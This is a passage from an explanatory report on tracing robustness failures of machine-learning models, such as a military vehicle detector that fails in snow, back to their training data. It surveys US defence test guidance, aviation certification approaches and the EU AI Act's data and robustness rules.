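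Neither process is clearly responsible for the form of the function, and neither column of the table mentions it. Suppose the detector's first layers reduce each photograph to a coarse grid. A dark truck on bare ground is still visible, but a truck under snow is indistinguishable from a snowdrift. No change to the training photographs would restore the lost detail. The Department recognises that data, model and learning algorithm interact, but it discusses the choice of architecture mainly as a matter of design, cost and difficulty of testing.

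Models from the same training procedure can fail differently by chance, and it is also unclear which process should check for this. The nearest entry is "reproducibility", under brittleness in the model column, but in the text this refers to repeated trials of one system, not repeated training runs. The Department of Defense's manual comes closer. It requires operational test planners to consider that the same training inputs may produce different models over several runs, but they can do so without anyone training a second model. The model process seems the natural place to handle both problems, since it already covers precautions against overfitting and could include asking the developers for the snow scores of models trained with several seeds.

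### Who may approve data and models

Each Department of Defense Component decides who accredits its data and models, but test staff may do much of the verification and validation even without the authority to accredit. The Department expects that these staff could work in a programme's own test team, a military service's operational test agency, or an office under the Secretary of Defense.

The guidebook predicts that testers will insist on accrediting independent test data. The manual for operational tests goes further and requires the test agency to withhold those data, working with a "trusted agent" that the programme manager helps to set up. The agency must also have access to the training data, which developers share in one direction only. But withholding test data is not the same as accrediting them. A test agency can withhold its snow images without anyone having formally approved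 them as suitable for a winter mission.

The manual is binding, but it covers only operational tests, not the whole of either process. It focuses on supervised learning and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It requires a plan for managing and validating datasets, including a record of their quality and limitations, but it does not include a method for accrediting a training set.

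### What the Department has issued since

Like the data process, the model process lacked official guidance in February 2025. The Department of Defense expected the Components to define procedures and standards for machine-learning models, but none had published any. The Department promised more detail on both processes in future editions, as those policies developed.

In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow announced that "a 2nd edition is planned". Their list of new and expanded topics included generative AI, risk management, reinforcement learning and formal methods, but not the assessment of data and models. In September, the same office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion volume on a different subject.

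The Department, which now issues documents as the Department of War, has since produced formal rules in related areas. Its manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February, prescribes procedures for testing systems against cyber threats. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, part of the annual defence authorisation act, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop a policy on the cybersecurity and associated governance of AI. The listed threats include model tampering and supply-chain attacks, so the policy is more relevant to poisoned data than to training data that lacks snow.

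Air Combat Command, part of the Air Force, has its own rules. *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), dated 27 May, is mandatory within the command and implements, among other documents, the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. Its requirements don't bind the Army or the Navy.

None of this is a Department-wide procedure for tracing a robustness failure to its data. In April 2026, the office responsible for the guidebook said on its home page, the Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, that it had no new updates or announcements. In May, the office still described its formally approved policy as "not yet available" on the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* page and referred readers to the guidebook.

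In June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed the February 2025 guidebook but no second edition. This is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since the log also omits the guidebook on autonomous systems and would not show an edition published later in the year. The same month, Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, were still asking whether the Department's ways of buying technology could keep pace with systems whose data and models keep changing.

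A programme manager who received the snow report under these rules would have to arrange the hand-offs in the programme's own test plan. The plan would need to name who can ask the developers for a retraining run and which authority can exclude snow from the detector's approved use during the runs.

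## What can be traced without the training data

The programme manager in the snow case can order a retraining run only if the contract provides for one. Many investigators have less access. Some receive the photographs but not the training software, some can only send images to the detector and read its outputs, and some can only fly the whole aircraft and observe the results.

### Four levels of access

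| Access | What investigators can conclude about snow | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and retraining | How far a specific change to the data reduces the failure | The effect of defects that nobody suspected |
| Data alone | Which defects exist, such as missing boxes or only 100 snow photographs | How much each defect contributed |
| Inputs and outputs alone | Which conditions and image features lead to a miss | Whether the data, the objective or the form of the function is responsible |
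| Complete system alone | That the aircraft fails to report vehicles in snow | Whether the detector is at fault at all |

Investigators who have the photographs but not the contractor's software can train their own detectors. Suppose five of these average 88 per cent in snow, compared with 55 for the contractor's models. The photographs are then good enough for a much better result, so the contractor's procedure is the most likely cause of the failure. If the investigators' detectors also average about 55, the data are a more likely cause, but a choice both teams made, such as minimising an average loss, could also explain the low scores.

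Investigators who have only inputs and outputs can still experiment on the images. They can take a summer photograph in which the detector finds a truck, then add snow to the roof in one copy and to the ground in another. In the 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends this kind of check, called metamorphic testing, for cases where nobody knows the correct output. Testers only need to know whether and how the output should change.

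The guidebook also describes LIME, a method that makes many altered versions of one input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear regression to them. The slopes indicate which parts of the input matter most. Some other explanation methods need more access. Computing Shapley values, for example, means retraining the model with different inputs left out.

Such experiments can give strong evidence about what a model responds to. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on X-rays, a test that needed only the model's inputs and outputs. But they could explain where the shortcut came from because they also knew that the positive and negative X-rays had different sources.

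Outputs can hint at a particular data defect, although different defects may produce the same output. Suppose the detector cannot distinguish between certain pale shapes in snow. Let v be the share of these shapes in the training photographs that really were vehicles, and a the share of those vehicles that the annotators boxed. The confidence that minimises the loss is

p = v × a

We can learn only the product of v and a from the model's output. We would expect a confidence of 0.4 if every shape was a vehicle and the annotators missed 60 per cent of them (v = 1, a = 0.4), but also if the labels were perfect and most of the shapes were snowdrifts (v = 0.4, a = 1).

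Carefully labelled test images narrow the possibilities. If 80 of 100 test shapes with confidence near 0.4 are vehicles, and the training photographs had the same mixture, the annotators boxed only about half of the vehicles among such shapes. But vehicles may have been rarer among such shapes in training, and a network's confidence can also be wrong for other reasons, such as overfitting. Someone has to look at the training photographs to tell which explanation is right.

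Access to the complete system alone leaves even more explanations open. The Department of Defense advises testers in this position to look for the failures typical of machine learning, such as sensitivity to small changes and poor worst-case performance, and to use simulation to search for them. These tests can find a failure without revealing its source. The guidebook lists five possible sources of poor mission performance:

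- unrepresentative data;
- a flawed decision algorithm;
- inaccurate information fed to that algorithm;
- poor integration of the AI into the system;
- problems between operator and machine that come from a flawed plan for using the system.

If the aircraft fails to report a truck, the detector may have missed it, the lens may have iced over, or a safety monitor may have suppressed a correct detection. Only the first of these concerns the training data. Investigators could tell them apart if the aircraft stored each image with the detector's raw output. Developers often remove the instruments that record this data before a system enters service. The Department suggests considering whether to keep them, despite the extra weight, power and cooling they require.

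### Data cards and model cards

Developers who don't share their data may still share the data card. They may also provide a model card, which describes the model's type, intended functions and uses, and known shortcomings. The Department of Defense treats a detailed model card as a good sign about a contractor's processes.

The Department also makes the stronger claim that a good model card is enough for testers to trace a model's performance from the system's requirements to its results. It expects them to use the data card to trace features of the training data to the model's outputs. This is too optimistic for robustness failures, because a card can contain only what the developers knew and chose to write down, and a developer who knew about the missing boxes would probably have corrected them.

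Suppose the detector's data card reports that reviewers checked the labels on a random sample of 200 photographs and found 99 per cent of the boxes correct. Since 1.25 per cent of the photographs show snow, the sample would contain two or three snow photographs on average. The reported figure could be accurate even if annotators had missed most of the vehicles in snow.

A card is also written before the failure, so it may not include information that investigators later need. If it gives a count for "snow" but not for "patchy snow", they need the photographs to count those showing patchy snow. Cards are most useful for deciding what to ask for next.

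### Buying access

The contract largely determines which level of access the government gets. The Department of Defense warns in the guidebook that most standard clauses predate the recent growth of machine learning. A clause about "data" may not cover the data used to train, validate and test a model, and a clause about "software" may not cover the model. Federal acquisition rules also presume that the government will generally not pay for data. Contracts outside those rules leave more room for negotiation.

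The guidebook advises testers to get involved before there is a contract, for instance when the government first asks companies what they could supply. Their main task is to explain what access is worth. A contractor may regard its synthetic images or model details as valuable intellectual property, so the government has to weigh the price of access against the savings in time and testing. The Department suggests that it may sometimes be worth inviting bids with different amounts of sharing.

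One bid for the vehicle detector might include only the finished model, a second might add the photographs, and a third might also add fifteen retraining runs. Without the runs, the manager might pay to relabel the old snow photographs. In the earlier example, relabeling raised the score in snow by 1 point, while adding 2,000 new snow photographs raised it by 27. The fifteen runs might cost little compared with spending a winter on the wrong repair.

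Even with the photographs, testers can't see information that the contractor never kept. The Department therefore also advises testers to consider the contractor's development records, such as how the model's performance changed over time. If the score in snow fell sharply after one update to the cleaning program, those records would point to a cause that the final dataset might not reveal.

### A runway detector judged by its tests

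Under DO-178C, the main standard for civil aircraft software, developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check it and the test results. These links show that the code meets every requirement and contains nothing extra. A trained network has no specific lines of code for a requirement such as finding the runway in snow, so engineers disagree about what should replace that link.

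*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes judging the finished model by its performance. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The paper argues that the test dataset and the information needed to recreate the trained model, including its weights, are enough to build a model and verify it for certification. It calls tracing the training data a healthy internal practice that "might not be as critical" for certification.

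One example is a network that finds runways in camera images during landing. Its training set had 23,442 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones, and a separate certification team held back 3,488 real images for testing. No landing had images in both the training and test sets. The network was allowed to fail in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches.

Nobody could easily demonstrate such a low rate by flying. With no failures at all, it would take about 30,000 independent approaches to show it at 95 per cent confidence. Durand and colleagues instead estimate the rate by a method called Bayesian safety validation:

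1. Describe the operating conditions by a few numbers, each with a probability distribution. The published example uses the angle of descent and the distance to the runway.
2. Simulate an approach under one set of conditions, and record whether the network fails.
3. Fit a simpler model that predicts where the network will fail, and use it to choose the next conditions to simulate.
4. Estimate the total probability of the conditions in which the simpler model predicts failure.

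In symbols, with P(c) for the probability of conditions c, and F(c) equal to 1 if the network fails under them and 0 otherwise:

P_fail = the sum of P(c) × F(c) over all conditions c

They deliberately stopped after 33 rounds to show what a developer should do when a model falls short. The estimate was 0.0058, 58 times the limit. The developer could switch the network on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the requirement. Alternatively, the developer could improve the model, in which case the certification team would describe the failures in general terms without handing over the test images.

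The best argument for this position is that approved data do not guarantee a good model. Many different models can come from the same training data, and passengers depend on the one that is installed. Durand and colleagues compare their approach to how engineers qualify hardware, by testing whether it performs. A rule for ordinary aircraft software lends some support. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that a check on source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation is certified too. Training is much less predictable than compilation, so a check on the training photographs should count for even less.

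However, the estimate is only as good as the list of conditions and the simulator. If nobody lists patchy snow, P_fail leaves it out, as a coverage measure would. Durand and colleagues want developers to validate the simulator through flight tests, but the published example doesn't include that step. Its two conditions were chosen to make the method easy to plot, and neither involves weather.

The method is also meant to inform approval decisions, not to explain failures. A test team could use it to show that the vehicle detector performs unacceptably in patchy snow, and an authority could refuse approval on that evidence alone. The developers would still need the training data to decide what to change.

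### Runway signs traced to files

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) give the data a much larger role, arguing that a dataset directly defines how a network behaves, so developers should treat it as a software requirement and verify it accordingly. Their system reads airport signs and could warn a pilot, or brake, if an aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

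The researchers wrote requirements for the images. The images had to come from three airports and cover four weather conditions (fair, rain, snow and fog), four times of day, and specified ranges of distance and camera position. The researchers tagged each image file with the conditions it met, and software linked each requirement to the matching files. A reviewer can look up the requirement for snow and open the 48 matching files.

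The published counts show how useful this can be. The four time-of-day tags cover 156, 144, 72 and 180 files, a total of 552, which matches the number of files tagged for distance. But the four weather tags cover 228, 108, 96 and 48, a total of only 480. If every image should have one weather tag, 72 files apparently lack one. Dmitriev and colleagues don't discuss the difference, which may not be an error, but a reviewer could find the 72 files in minutes.

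Counting each tag separately can still leave missing combinations unnoticed. The dataset has 48 files from San Diego and 48 with snow, and those counts would be the same whether all the snow images came from San Diego or none did. Because the tags are attached to individual files, a reviewer could also check which tags occur together.

The links stop at the dataset, and Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace requirements through the network itself. To compensate, they added a second network. The two networks had different designs and developers, and used images from different flight simulators. A monitor blocked the output if their outputs disagreed about the sign or placed it in clearly different positions. Of the 23 certification objectives in their analysis, the researchers met 14 directly and 4 by testing the network instead of the final code. They justified the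 other 5 by the use of two networks and a monitor.

Two networks offer less protection against a gap in the requirements. Both datasets had to satisfy the same list of conditions, so a condition missing from the list could be missing from both. Suppose two vehicle detectors each fail on 45 per cent of snow images. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 20 per cent of the images. If they fail because neither dataset contains patchy snow, they could both fail on up to 45 per cent. A monitor that looks only for disagreement would miss every image on which both detectors report nothing.

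The best argument for tracing files is that it can reveal a shortage of data before anyone trains a model, including for conditions too rare or dangerous to test often. It also gives investigators somewhere to start after a failure. But the study demonstrates a method using only simulated images, so it doesn't show how well the system reads real signs. It also doesn't include a failure that the researchers traced to its cause.

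Durand and colleagues also keep versions of every dataset, record changes to labels and want developers to be able to reproduce earlier models. They disagree with Dmitriev and colleagues mainly about what a certification authority needs to see. Tests of the finished model are more direct evidence for approval, but a list of 48 snow files is far more useful than a failure probability for tracing a failure in snow. Only retraining can show whether those files contributed to the failure.

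### Aviation guidance and the draft standard

European regulators have so far published guidance for the less autonomous uses of machine learning. Issue 02 of the concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers Level 1 applications, in which AI assists people, and Level 2 applications, in which AI works with them. Dmitriev and colleagues compared their work with the 2023 version of the concept paper and found no objective that corresponded to tracing requirements through a network.

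A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has been working since 2019 on a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to cover the whole process from data management to certification. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the first version will apply only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The vehicle detector is such a model.

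EUROCAE at one point gave 31 December 2025 as the target date for the standard, but by August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A report with supporting information is still a draft, and EUROCAE's target for it is 30 June 2027.

Research has moved on to more critical systems. The runway sign system was designed for assurance level C, which covers failures with major but not catastrophic effects. In July 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a research report on assuring a system at level A, the most demanding level.

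### Data and robustness in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also has separate rules for data and for performance. Article 10 requires the datasets used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires the finished system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life.

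Both duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider may divide the work among teams, but it cannot avoid responsibility for a failure by blaming one of them. This is simpler than the American defence arrangement, where different authorities may approve the data and the model.

Article 10 also links the two subjects by requiring providers to identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and to work out how to address them. If a detector's poor performance in snow breached Article 15, and the cause was a lack of snow photographs in the data, the provider would have to address that gap under Article 10. The Act does not prescribe a method for finding the cause of a failure. It lists data poisoning under cybersecurity in Article 15, whereas the US guidebook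 makes it part of the data process.

By law, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must generally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Market surveillance authorities can obtain the training, validation and test data from the provider when their work requires it.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some in policing and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under certain EU laws. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover the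 vehicle detector. The two articles do not apply directly to civil aircraft, which have their own EU safety rules.

### Pre-trained models with undisclosed data

Even a provider with perfect records of its own data may not know what data its model learned from. Developers often take a network that someone else trained on a large general collection and continue training it on their own examples. Durand and colleagues did this with their runway detector, whose starting weights came from training on two well-known public image collections. They recommend tracing the data behind such models as carefully as the developer's own data, but note that large companies usually train these models on very expensive equipment. Repeating that training may be impossible in practice even when the data are public.

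If some of the training data are secret, investigators can still run a retraining test on the part they control. Suppose the vehicle detector started from a company's pre-trained network. The engineers can change their own 8,000 photographs, retrain from the same starting weights and measure how the detector's performance in snow changes. They can then see what their photographs contributed, given that starting point.

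The engineers can also start from a different network. If detectors built on the company's network average 55 per cent in snow, and detectors built on another network with the same photographs average 75 per cent, the choice of network is a cause of the failure. But the two networks probably differ in design and training method as well as in data, so the engineers cannot conclude that the company's images lacked snow. Fang and colleagues faced a similar limit with OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training set was proprietary.

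The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. It must include the types of data and their approximate size, the main public datasets, and the internet domains from which the provider collected the most material. It must also state whether the provider used licensed, user or synthetic data.

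Such a summary could show that a model learned mostly from web pages, which might be a reason to test it on aerial photographs before relying on it. It does not list individual files or labels, so nobody could use it to count vehicles in snow or find missing bounding boxes. A pre-trained network that only recognises objects in images may not count as a general-purpose model, and its developer would then not have to publish even a summary.
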